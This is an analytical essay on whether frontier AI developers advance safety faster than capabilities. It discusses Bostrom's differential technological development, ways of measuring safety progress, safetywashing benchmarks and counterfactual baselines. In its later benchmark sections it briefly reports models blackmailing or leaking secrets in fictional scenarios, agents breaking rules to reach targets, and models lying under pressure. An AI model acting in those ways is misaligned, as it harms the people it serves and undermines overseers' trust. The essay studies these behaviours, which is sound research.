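# Advancing AI safety faster than capabilities: a developer's own record versus its effect on the whole field

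## Where the idea comes from and what it leaves open

An artificial intelligence (AI) company does two kinds of work that affect how dangerous the technology becomes. *Capabilities* are what AI systems can do, such as writing software or designing a protein, and the word also covers work that makes systems more able in general, such as training larger models or finding better ways to train them. *Safety work* aims to make AI systems behave as their makers intend, to check whether they do, or to prevent serious harm from them. Examples include testing whether a new model would help somebody grow a pathogen and training the model to refuse such requests.

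A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are examples, and each works on both safety and capabilities. Supporters and critics of these companies often ask whether one of them advances safety faster than capabilities. The question rests on the idea that protective technology should arrive before dangerous technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, "differential technological development", in 2002, when he was at least as worried about microscopic robots as about AI.

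### Bostrom's principle

That philosopher was Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, who was surveying existential risks, events that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) began by doubting that bans work. He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, probably nobody can prevent its development. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so someone will break a ban, at least where the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, and his example was the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals. But if the banned technology is a destructive robot that copies itself in the natural environment, a single violation could cause an existential catastrophe.

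People may be unable to choose which technologies the world ends up with, but they have some influence over how fast each one arrives and potentially over the order. Bostrom favoured a policy he called *differential technological development*, which he defined as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". He gave special weight to beneficial technologies that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

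The order in which technologies arrive matters even if they all arrive eventually. Suppose a weapon and the defence against it are both certain to exist by some later date. The danger is greatest while people have the weapon but lack the defence, and changing the order of arrival can shorten or remove that interval. Bostrom thought that molecular nanotechnology (machinery built to atomic precision) would by default produce a dangerous interval, because a destructive replicator looked considerably easier to build than a global defence against one. He wanted defences to be in place before offensive capabilities became available to many independent powers. He was worried about proliferation, because once many parties share a technology, it is very hard to stop it spreading further. For biotechnology, he recommended promoting vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear and sensors,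 while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Nielsen (2024) challenges the premise about bans in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, commenting on Bostrom's passage almost line by line and finding it too dismissive. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on a house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen adds that a technology's commercial potential can change. Public opposition seems to have made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive to pursue that nobody developed them, even without a law against them.

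The historical record partly supports both sides. In the book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg reviews attempts to suppress technologies from margarine to blinding laser weapons and concludes that no ban was completely effective. Bans did better where the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people wanted it, or where one authority could decide and enforce, and worse where the incentives were strong and many parties had a stake. Frontier AI has features of both cases. Its data centres are hard to hide, and the machines that print the most advanced chips come from ASML, which Nielsen describes as a de facto monopoly and which the United States has pressed to restrict sales to China. But a great many people want the product, and several companies and governments are competing to have it. Bostrom's premise is therefore weaker for frontier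 AI than for his nanobots, which he imagined as needing no large plant. This matters because a company relies on the same premise when it says that somebody else would build the technology anyway.

### Who "we" are, and who is responsible

Bostrom claimed that we can affect the timing of technologies, but added that the extent "depends on how we define 'we'". He did not pursue this qualification. All of humanity acting together could slow any technology, and could also enforce the bans that he had just called impracticable. A single laboratory can slow very little besides its own work. The principle is most useful to an actor in between, such as a government or a large funder, that has real influence over several technologies but full control of none.

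A few sentences later, Bostrom used "we" in a narrower sense. He wrote that developments which help offence and defence equally are neutral for security, except when they are made by "countries we identify as responsible". In that case, he considered them advantageous to the extent that they increase our technological superiority over our potential enemies. This "we" must be one side in a contest, because humanity as a whole has no rival.

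The exception can easily be extended into an argument for building frontier AI. It makes the value of a technology depend partly on who develops it, and a company that considers itself more careful than its competitors can apply the same reasoning to its own capability work. Bostrom was writing about countries, however, and he offered no test of responsibility, so his wording lets the party that stands to gain the advantage decide who counts as responsible.

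The principle was not at first an argument for slowing AI. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far beyond human intellect) among the ways humanity might go extinct, but he also put superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting". His reasoning was again about the order in which technologies arrive. He reasoned that we would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, but that if it came early it could help with the remaining dangers, for instance by speeding up work on defences against nanotechnology. He thought that developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The EA Forum entry *Differential progress* accordingly describes the proposal as an alternative to slowing technological progress as a whole.

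Nielsen calls this passage remarkable but notes that superintelligence would make matters worse by arriving early if it helped the makers of replicators more than the makers of defences. He suspects that few people today would count work on superintelligence as differential technological development. He also wonders how much such judgements merely reflect the danger people are discussing at the time, which was nanotechnology in 2002 and is AI now.

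Bostrom himself has not come to advocate a long delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he models when to launch superintelligence and finds that, for many settings of the model, it is best to move quickly to human-level general AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. The model counts only the interests of people now alive, who would continue to die of age and disease during a delay. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations to other work, and counting them could well favour a longer wait.

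### From technologies in general to AI safety

The wording people now use about AI companies owes more to Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wrote about AI risk in 2012. They widened Bostrom's idea to *differential intellectual progress* because some of the problems they cared about, in decision theory and value theory, were not technological. In the passage quoted in LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress*, they recommend that progress on AI safety problems outpace progress on AI capability, so that safe superhuman AI comes before superhuman AI of any arbitrary kind. They treated speed as a means to that order, which people can lose sight of when they compare only speeds.

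Later writers have also tended to emphasize one half of Bostrom's principle, speeding up protective work, over the other half, slowing down risky work. Michael Aird, writing for Convergence Analysis, tentatively suggests that speeding up protective work is often better, partly because people resent restrictions. Sandberg also concentrates on speeding things up, and notes that a protective project needs only one willing funder, whereas restraint fails as soon as one party defects. Both points are reasonable, but a company that funds a lot of safety research while racing to build stronger models is following only half of the principle.

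*Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), is the fullest academic restatement of the idea. Sandberg, a co-author, summarizes its principle as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." Sandbrink and colleagues distinguish three types of technology that can reduce risk, and Sandberg's chapter gives examples.

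| Kind | How it lowers the risk | Sandberg's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Modifies the risky technology itself | Carbon capture at a power plant; code locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive technology | Leaves the risky technology as it is and protects against it | Seat belts and airbags |
| Substitute technology | Delivers the same benefit with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels |

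Most of what AI companies call safety work falls in the first row, since it changes the model or the conditions of its use. For biotechnology, Sandberg recommends better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. This would be a defence against a model that helped someone design a pathogen, and people with no connection to an AI company could build it.

Sandbrink and colleagues grew more modest about the idea as they revised it. In the abstract of the first version, they proposed a "principle" of responsible innovation. The December 2023 revision presented it as one way to generate options, which policymakers would then have to weigh more broadly, and the journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), dropped the old name. In every version, the idea depended in practice on someone foreseeing what a technology will do and someone being able to alter its timing. The researchers found that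 both are sometimes possible.

Foresight is the harder requirement to meet, and Nielsen doubts that the categories are firm enough to guide funding. A missile shield seems defensive, but it can also make a country less afraid of retaliation if it strikes first. A nuclear force kept for retaliation can devastate another country, though its purpose is to deter war. The same problem arises in AI on a smaller scale. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer to use, but also more useful and easier to sell, so one person may classify the method as safety work and another as capabilities work.

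People have used the principle to support quite different policies. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a version that might delay advanced AI and other risky technologies, such as synthetic biology, while investing in safety research. This is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom recommended for superintelligence twenty years earlier, and it would require a degree of coordination that may be hard to achieve. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) says that a related view, that the world should gain time to develop protective measures, is widespread among frontier AI companies.

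### Whose progress counts

Nielsen summarises differential technological development as an idea about what humanity should do, which is the natural way to read it. Sandbrink and colleagues write for governments and research funders, and mention companies only under corporate social responsibility. When the idea is applied to humanity as a whole, there is no question of whose progress to count, because the comparison includes all safety work and all capability work. There are also no outsiders who might react.

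A company does only part of the field's work, and what it does may change what others do. Bostrom raised a similar problem for countries elsewhere in the 2002 paper, where he asked whether national laws against a destructive form of nanotechnology would bring any real safety if less scrupulous countries went ahead regardless. Similarly, a company that stopped building stronger models tomorrow would have an excellent record from then on, but the world might be little safer for it. A company that adopts the principle therefore has to decide whether to apply it to its own work or to the whole field, and its claim to advance safety faster than capabilities could mean either.

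On the *firm-level reading*, the claim is true if the company's safety work advances faster than its capability work. On the *field-level reading*, it is true if safety across all developers advances faster relative to capabilities than it would have without the company.

Suppose existing developers employ 400 researchers, 10 on safety and 390 on capabilities. A new company then opens with 100 researchers, 20 on safety and 80 on capabilities. The company fails on the firm-level reading because it has four capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. But it changes the field's ratio from one safety researcher for every 39 on capabilities to about one for every 16 (30 against 470). Measured by headcount, a crude stand-in for progress, it passes on the field-level reading because a larger share of its researchers work on safety than at the existing developers.

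The second verdict depends on an assumption about what the newcomer's staff would otherwise have done. Suppose that its 20 safety researchers would have done the same work at the older companies, and that its 80 capability researchers would have stayed out of AI. Then the field without the company would have had 30 people on safety and 390 on capabilities, a ratio of 1 to 13, and the company has made that ratio worse, even though its own staff list is the same under either assumption.

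## Judging a developer by its own record, and what would refute the claim

Judging a developer by its own record doesn't require guessing what its staff would otherwise have done. Anyone with access to the developer's records and models could check the claim. But the claim that a developer's safety work is ahead of its capability work can mean at least four different things, and it can be true in one sense and false in another.

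### Four versions of the claim

The simplest version is based on *share of effort*, and a company passes if it puts at least a stated fraction of its staff or computing power into safety work. In mid-2023, for example, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team, whose job was to prevent AI from disempowering humanity or wiping it out.

A company can put in a lot of effort and achieve little, so another test uses the *ratio of results*, which is the improvement in safety divided by the improvement in capabilities over the same period. The company passes if the ratio reaches a level set beforehand. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) says it is important that "the ratio of safety progress to capability progress" increases, but it gives no level, so a company could comply by slightly raising a very low ratio. The same passage calls it a false dichotomy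 to talk about safety and capabilities separately, since the two are correlated in many ways. That may well be true of how the research gets done, but calculating the ratio still requires measuring the two separately.

On the *growth-rate* version, a company passes if its safety work grows by a larger percentage than its capability work. This is perhaps the most natural meaning of "faster", but it is easy to satisfy from a small base. Suppose a firm goes from 5 to 10 safety staff in a year, and from 1,000 to 1,500 capability staff. The firm passes because its safety staff grew by 100% and its capability staff by 50%. Yet safety's share of the staff has only risen from 0.5% to 0.7%, and the gap has widened from 995 people to 1,490. If both growth rates continued, the gap would keep widening until year 17. Safety staff would first outnumber capability staff in year 19, when the firm would employ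 more than two million of each.

"Faster" can also refer to absolute amounts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a gap as AI capability minus our capacity to control it, so the gap widens whenever capability gains more units per year than control does, whatever their percentage growth. The paper warns that this formula isn't evidence that capability is outpacing control. The definition also works only if capability and control are measured on fixed scales with a common unit, which staff numbers have but most results don't.

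Whether a developer's safety has improved faster than its capabilities can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, and the refusal rate rises from 90% to 99%. That is a 10% increase in refusals and a tenfold reduction in failures. Engineers sometimes count "nines of reliability", as Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) do in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, with the formula k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. On that scale the company has gone from one nine to two, an increase of 100%. If its capability score rose by 50% over the same period, safety grew more slowly than capabilities when measured by refusal rate, but faster when measured in nines.

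The same difficulty affects the Shanghai AI Lab's "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should rise together along a diagonal. *R²AI* (2025) endorses the law and reports that leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, scored much higher on capability than on safety. A 45-degree angle is meaningful only if a point of safety is equivalent to a point of capability, and no one has established how the two scales compare.

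Under the *adequacy* version, a company passes if it has sufficient protections against each model's dangers before training or releasing that model, with no comparison of amounts. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) announced a plan to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if the company could meet safety standards, and to let an independent organization evaluate the models' capabilities and safety. Anthropic's later scaling policy and Safe Superintelligence's pledge to keep safety ahead of capabilities are other examples.

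Whether a developer's safety work is adequate has little to do with how much effort goes into it. Two safety engineers may be enough for a company whose only model sorts spam. But a company with half its staff on safety is still doing inadequate work if it releases a model that can help with a biological weapon and whose safeguards a determined teenager can get around. Protections can also improve quickly and still be too weak.

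### Who could refute each version

A claim like this is useful only if we can say what observation would refute it and someone can make that observation.

| Version | Refuting observation | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of effort | Staff lists or computing logs with a smaller safety share than the company stated | Employees, or an auditor with access to internal records |
| Ratio of results | Safety gains too small, relative to capability gains, to reach the stated ratio on tests fixed in advance | Outside researchers for released models; for others, the company and anyone it admits |
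| Growth rate | Two measurements under the same rules, with a larger percentage rise in capabilities than in safety | Auditors for staff and computing power; outside researchers for test scores |
| Adequacy | One model that the company trained or released although its protections fell short of the stated standard | Outside testers, attackers and users after release; before that, staff or an evaluator with early access |

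OpenAI's pledge shows how much the share version depends on information from insiders. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited sources familiar with the superalignment team's work who said the team never received the promised computing resources. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reported in April 2026 that the team got only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. People outside OpenAI could read the team's papers but could not learn from them what fraction of the company's chips the team had.

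Old hardware also affects the count. If a tenth of a company's chips are its slowest, they provide much less than a tenth of its computing power. The total needs a date as well, because a fifth of what a company owns today will be a far smaller share once it builds its next data centre.

The claim that every model had sufficient protection is easier to refute than to confirm. One clear failure disproves it, and outsiders can often find such a failure once they can use the model. A long run of passed tests proves much less, since the testers may have missed something. Even the refutation depends on the company having said beforehand which dangers and kinds of attacker the protection must cover, and how many failures it will accept. Without such a standard, the company can call any breach tolerable. If the promise covers training as well as release, the public will usually learn of a violation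 during training only when an employee or an evaluator given access talks about it.

### Deciding which work is safety work

Three of the four versions require someone to sort a company's work or improvements into safety and capabilities. Anthropic sorts its research into three categories. Capabilities research makes systems generally better at tasks, for example through more efficient language models. *Alignment capabilities* research develops new ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. *Alignment science* investigates whether those methods work, by probing models for bad behaviour or studying their internal computations. Anthropic compares the last two to a team that builds defences and a team that attacks them.

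The difficulty is deciding whether the middle category counts as safety. A hypothetical company with 60 researchers on capabilities, 25 on alignment capabilities and 15 on alignment science has a safety share of 40% if the middle group counts and 15% if it doesn't. If the company then hires 25 more people, all for alignment capabilities, its safety staff grows by more than 60% on the broad definition and not at all on the narrow one.

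The best-known dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about AI risk did much of the early work, and the method then helped turn language models into popular products. Anthropic maintains that RLHF was safety research, because its own later work on Constitutional AI (training a model against a written list of principles) and on automated attacks would have been impossible without it. Anthropic also argues that if alignment research makes models more valuable, other developers may invest more in it.

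Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), and Oliver Habryka criticized it in the comments. Habryka held that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano answered that the chat interface and free access mattered more, and that training on well-written example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. They ended up fairly close on the size of the effect. Christiano was willing to accept that AI investment had risen by 2–5%, and estimated that advanced AI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had simply not released ChatGPT. Habryka thought the extra investment would do several times more than ordinary AI investment to bring dangerous systems closer.

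They disagreed mostly about what RLHF led to and whether somebody else would soon have done the same. Nobody can settle either question from a company's staff list. RLHF is safety work if classified by what the researchers intended, but much of it is capability work if classified by what it did for the product.

Richard Ngo doubts that anyone can classify research by its effects. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), he points out that methods for catching a model's mistakes also yield better training data, and that tools for inspecting a model's internals can draw out more capable behaviour. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about what the main danger is. Ngo proposes classifying research by its character instead. Work is closer to alignment the more it focuses on a model's worst behaviour rather than its average behaviour, and the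 more it tries to understand the model's cognition rather than just change what it does. RLHF falls somewhere in between, since it is an engineering method aimed at somewhat worse cases than the average.

Ngo also thinks that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities work, since it improves performance in some narrow application and is unlikely to generalize. Ngo therefore considers published comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading. This is less of a problem for a single company, but someone still has to decide how to classify staff such as the engineers who maintain its billing system. The sensible course is to fix the categories before counting, keep them the same from year to year, and publish the totals both ways, with the disputed category counted once as safety work and once as capabilities work. If the company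 passes both ways, the RLHF dispute doesn't affect the verdict.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

Even a project that everybody calls safety research may advance capabilities, which Hendrycks and Mazeika call a *capabilities externality*. A researcher trying to raise a model's score on a safety test could make the model safer and no more capable, or safer and also more capable. The researcher could report the same safety gain in both cases, but the second adds to whatever dangers come with greater capability.

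Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by judging better how sure it should be, or by lying less. Knowing more facts is a general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. Training on users' preferences also raises general capabilities, because users prefer smarter models. Improving capabilities can also improve safety. Training a model first on a large general dataset makes it more accurate, more robust and easier to monitor.

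Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much any proposed safety method improves both the safety goal and standard measures of general ability. A method counts as a *differential* improvement if it shifts the balance towards safety. More cautious researchers can insist that it leave general ability roughly unchanged. This standard is stricter than Anthropic's, which counts commercial usefulness partly in a method's favour. The disagreement is about whether useful safety methods encourage caution in other developers more than they speed everyone up, which no measurement on a single model can settle.

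Both measurements use the same model, with and without the method. Companies more often report how a new model's scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) compare with an old model's. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-authored, investigated whether such scores show anything beyond the new model being more capable.

Ren and colleagues collected results for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. As each model's capabilities score, they used the weighted combination of its results that varied most across the models, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, flipped where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.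 This correlation ranges from −100% for exactly reversed rankings to 100% for identical ones. They treated anything under 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for experiments on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
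| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Not simply echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity | −87.5% |

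Around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capabilities. A company could raise its score on these by training a larger model, without doing any safety work, and present the result as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this *safetywashing*. They attribute it to public relations, to researchers who want grants, and to the habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. That habit would also distort any staff count based on team names.

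A developer's apparent safety progress can depend on which metric it uses. *Calibration* is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy, which measures calibration, plus accuracy times one minus accuracy, which shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 95% of the time and always states 95%. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05, where lower is better. A developer that replaced the first model with the second could report a fivefold improvement in "calibration" that came entirely from accuracy.

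These correlations undermine the ratio and growth versions of the firm-level claim, because part of the supposed safety gain is capability gain. They matter less for the adequacy version, since if larger models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, they are safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. The strongly negative correlations are more important for adequacy, because they mean that some dangers grow with capability unless the developer addresses them.

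Ren and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that produced random numbers would have a low correlation too.

### What researchers have found since

The models in that study are now old, but the problem persists with newer ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. The main analysis left out eight benchmarks because they separated the models poorly or had formatting problems. Rankings on ethics benchmarks agreed more with rankings on capability benchmarks than with each other. Benchmarks for the same safety property often agreed only weakly, both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones. A word such as "bias" may cover several distinct properties, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are bad.

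One of their examples is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A typical item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning benchmarks more than rankings on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model. Ren and colleagues had already criticized Google DeepMind in 2024 for presenting results on the unambiguous half of BBQ as a measure of safety.

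A high score can also mean very little on its own. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four benchmarks for AI agents, systems that take actions with software tools. One benchmark, R-Judge, has a model label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested, even though those five could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

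Researchers have had some success in measuring safety separately from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) first elicits what a model believes, then pressures it to say something else, and counts a lie only when the statement contradicts the belief. On this measure, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability and their reluctance to use dangerous capabilities.

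But the relationship varies with the kind of safety and the choice of models. In Wang and colleagues' original set of about 20 models, those with more knowledge were better at ordinary tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but more inclined to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (−0.44 with safe behaviour). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 when the researchers extended the comparison to 40 models. An apparent trade-off between two of the safety benchmarks, −0.64 among seven models, disappeared among 18. A company's last three or four models may therefore be too few to judge it by.

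Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety from one developer to another. They do not claim to know the cause, and each developer contributed only a few models. But the finding is consistent with the firm-level reading's assumption that a developer's own choices affect how safe its models are.

The most direct test of the growth version is to run a company's older and newer models through the same scenarios. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) did this for nine product families, using 40 scenarios in which an agent could reach its target by breaking a rule. The newer model broke the rules less often than its predecessor in five families and more often in four. Some of these differences may be noise. The paper most emphasizes the deterioration in the Grok and GPT families.

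*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test built around human rights, offers a similar comparison for more recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher on capability than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. Two of Google's Gemini models scored about 0.6 points higher on capability than Gemini 3 Flash, but at most 0.11 points higher on avoiding harm. These results would count against a developer's claim that safety grew faster than capabilities between these models, at least for the kinds of harm in this test.

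To judge a company fairly by its results, the judge should therefore choose the tests and units before seeing any scores. Each danger needs several tests, including some on which a more capable model doesn't automatically score higher. The old and new models should be given the same tasks, with enough repetitions to distinguish a change from noise, and the company shouldn't be the only one running the tests. A company that fails this comparison may still have adequate protections if they previously exceeded what was needed.

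### Cases that strain the firm-level reading

Suppose a company employs 100 people on safety and 400 on capabilities, then moves 200 of the capability researchers to a partner firm that keeps supplying it with models. The same 500 people are still doing the same work, but the company's safety share rises from 20% to 33%. The company also passes a test that compares growth in safety and capability staff, because its capability staff has halved while its safety staff has stayed the same size.

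Accountants deal with a comparable trick by making a parent company include the subsidiaries it controls in its own accounts. Someone judging an AI company could likewise count all the capability work that the company controls, pays for or receives models from. Some cases would take judgement, such as a cloud provider that invests in a developer. The adequacy version is less vulnerable here if the promise covers every model the company releases, whoever trained it.

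Even with better accounting, a developer can have a good record without affecting the field. A laboratory of 30 people, 25 of them on safety, might train one small model a year, test it with great care, publish nothing and have no customers. It could pass on all four versions. That would be the right verdict on whether the laboratory behaves responsibly, and it would help someone deciding whether to work there or trust its model. But Bostrom's principle was about the order in which technologies reach the world, and that order would be the same if the laboratory closed.

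Published capability work creates the opposite problem, because a small part of a developer's own record can have very large effects elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally does not publish its capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. An imaginary twin with the same staff, computers and safeguards that published every improvement would match Anthropic on share of effort, results, growth and adequacy, even though it would be handing each advance to its competitors. Something like this has already happened. As Christiano mentions in the RLHF discussion, ordinary researchers working on language at Google introduced the transformer, the network design on which OpenAI then based its GPT models. The 2017 paper had eight authors, a tiny fraction of Google's researchers, and every frontier developer has since built on their design.

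## Judging a developer by the difference it makes to the field

How much Google changed the field by publishing the transformer depends on how soon somebody else would have found the same design. If another group would have published it six months later, Google brought the field forward by about six months. If nobody would have found it for five years, the effect was far larger. This can't be determined from Google's staff lists and test scores, because it depends on what would have happened if Google hadn't published the design.

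The field-level reading therefore depends on a *baseline*, the alternative course of events that we compare with the actual one. One possible baseline is that the developer never existed. Whichever baseline we choose, we add up the safety work of all developers in each course of events and subtract the baseline total from the actual total, then do the same for capability work.

### What goes into the difference

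The developer's own work is the easiest part to observe. From it we have to subtract *displacement*, the share that others would have done anyway. Then we add two effects on other developers. *Rivals' reaction* is the extra capability work they do because this developer competes with them, and *safety spillover* is the safety work or practice they take up because of it. In symbols:

- change in capability work = C × (1 − d) + R
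- change in safety work = S × (1 − e) + P

C and S are the developer's own capability work and safety work, d and e (each between 0 and 1) are the displaced shares of C and S, R is the rivals' reaction, and P is the safety spillover.

A company that argues somebody else would build the technology anyway is claiming that d is close to 1. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar claim when he writes that not building AI may just place it in the hands of authoritarian powers (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The two displaced shares can differ a lot. Customers pay for capable models, so other companies have a reason to fill any gap, whereas safety work that nobody pays for may go undone. A company with a high d and a low e looks good when judged by its effect on the whole field, so its managers have an obvious interest in believing that its d is high and its e is low.

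A developer that foresees its rivals' reaction can't leave R out of the effects of its own choice, even though the rivals decide for themselves how many people to hire and are answerable for that decision. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act benefits or harms people if they would have fared differently had the agent acted otherwise, even if other people's acts were also part of the cause.

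R and P also tend to rise and fall together. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way safety practices spread: recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best for the leading company, and concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. A developer that slowed down to reduce R might therefore lose some of P.

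### One company against three baselines

In the earlier example, a company employs 20 safety researchers and 80 capability researchers, while all other developers together employ 10 safety researchers and 390 capability researchers. This version also assumes that the other developers employ 40 of their capability researchers only to keep up with the company, and 4 of their safety researchers only because they copied its practices.

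Suppose the company had never existed, 30 of its capability researchers and 5 of its safety researchers had done the same work for rivals, and the rest had gone into other industries. The field would then have had 390 − 40 + 30 = 380 people on capabilities and 10 − 4 + 5 = 11 on safety.

The company could also exist but build more slowly. It would keep its 20 safety researchers but employ only 40 people on capabilities, and 15 of the other 40 would go to rivals. The rivals would feel less pressure and hire 20 fewer capability researchers. They would also take less notice of what the company does about safety and hire 2 fewer safety researchers. The field would then have 425 capability researchers and 28 safety researchers.

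In the final scenario, the company closes today and its staff look for work elsewhere. Rivals hire all 80 of its capability researchers but have room for only 10 of its 20 safety researchers. The rivals keep the practices they have already copied and still compete with one another, so they lay nobody off. The field then has 470 capability researchers and 20 safety researchers.

| Course of events | Safety researchers | Capability researchers | Capability researchers per safety researcher |
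|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 30 | 470 | 15.7 |
| The company never existed | 11 | 380 | 34.5 |
| The company builds more slowly | 28 | 425 | 15.2 |
| The company's staff work elsewhere | 20 | 470 | 23.5 |

The company passes easily when compared with a world where it never existed, even though it has added 90 people to capabilities and only 19 to safety. It narrowly fails when compared with a slower version of itself, because the faster pace brings 45 more people into capability work and only 2 more into safety. It passes again if its staff would otherwise work elsewhere, but only because rivals had no room for 10 of its 20 safety researchers. If rivals would have hired all 20, the company would make no difference on this comparison.

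Which of these baselines is right depends on the decision being made. Founders deciding whether to start a company should ask what the field would look like without it. A board setting next year's budget should compare building quickly with building slowly, since the company already exists. A government considering closing the company needs to know where the staff would go. Amodei's comparison is with a world in which Anthropic didn't exist. Even if that comparison favours Anthropic, it leaves open whether the company should build as fast as it does. A company that can choose its baseline after the fact can usually find one that makes it look good, so a claim about its effect on the field means very little without a stated baseline.

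### The whole company and its next model

A company's overall effect on the field is also a poor guide to the effect its next model, or its next year of work, will have. A company might publish one excellent safety method in its first year, see every rival adopt it, and spend the next nine years mostly making models more capable. Its effect over the ten years could be good even if the effect of its tenth year of work was bad, because rivals would keep using the method whatever the company did that year.

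In November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to the pretraining (the main training run) of its next model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Most of the six weeks isn't lost because research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

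Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that doing so throughout the coming acceleration would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay can exceed 14 days because the wait recurs with each new model. But the delays don't simply add up, because researchers keep working in the meantime with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

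These are forecasts from one family of models, with wide uncertainty. Even if they are right, we can't scale them up to find Anthropic's total effect. A six-week delay that sets the field back two or three days doesn't imply that six years without Anthropic would have set it back about four months. Parfit's unfinished draft *What We Together Do* (1988) explains when such scaling works. He imagines people pouring pints of water into a cart that will take it to thirsty men in the desert. Until the cart is full, every pint does the same good, so the effect of one more pint equals the average. Once it is full, another pint only makes it overflow. In intermediate cases, each addition does a little less than the one before. AI development could follow any of these patterns, and a fifth frontier developer may change much less than the second did.

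### Parfit on shares of a joint result

Several developers usually contribute to the same advance. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that dividing a joint result among its contributors, an approach he called the *Share-of-the-Total View*, leads to bad decisions.

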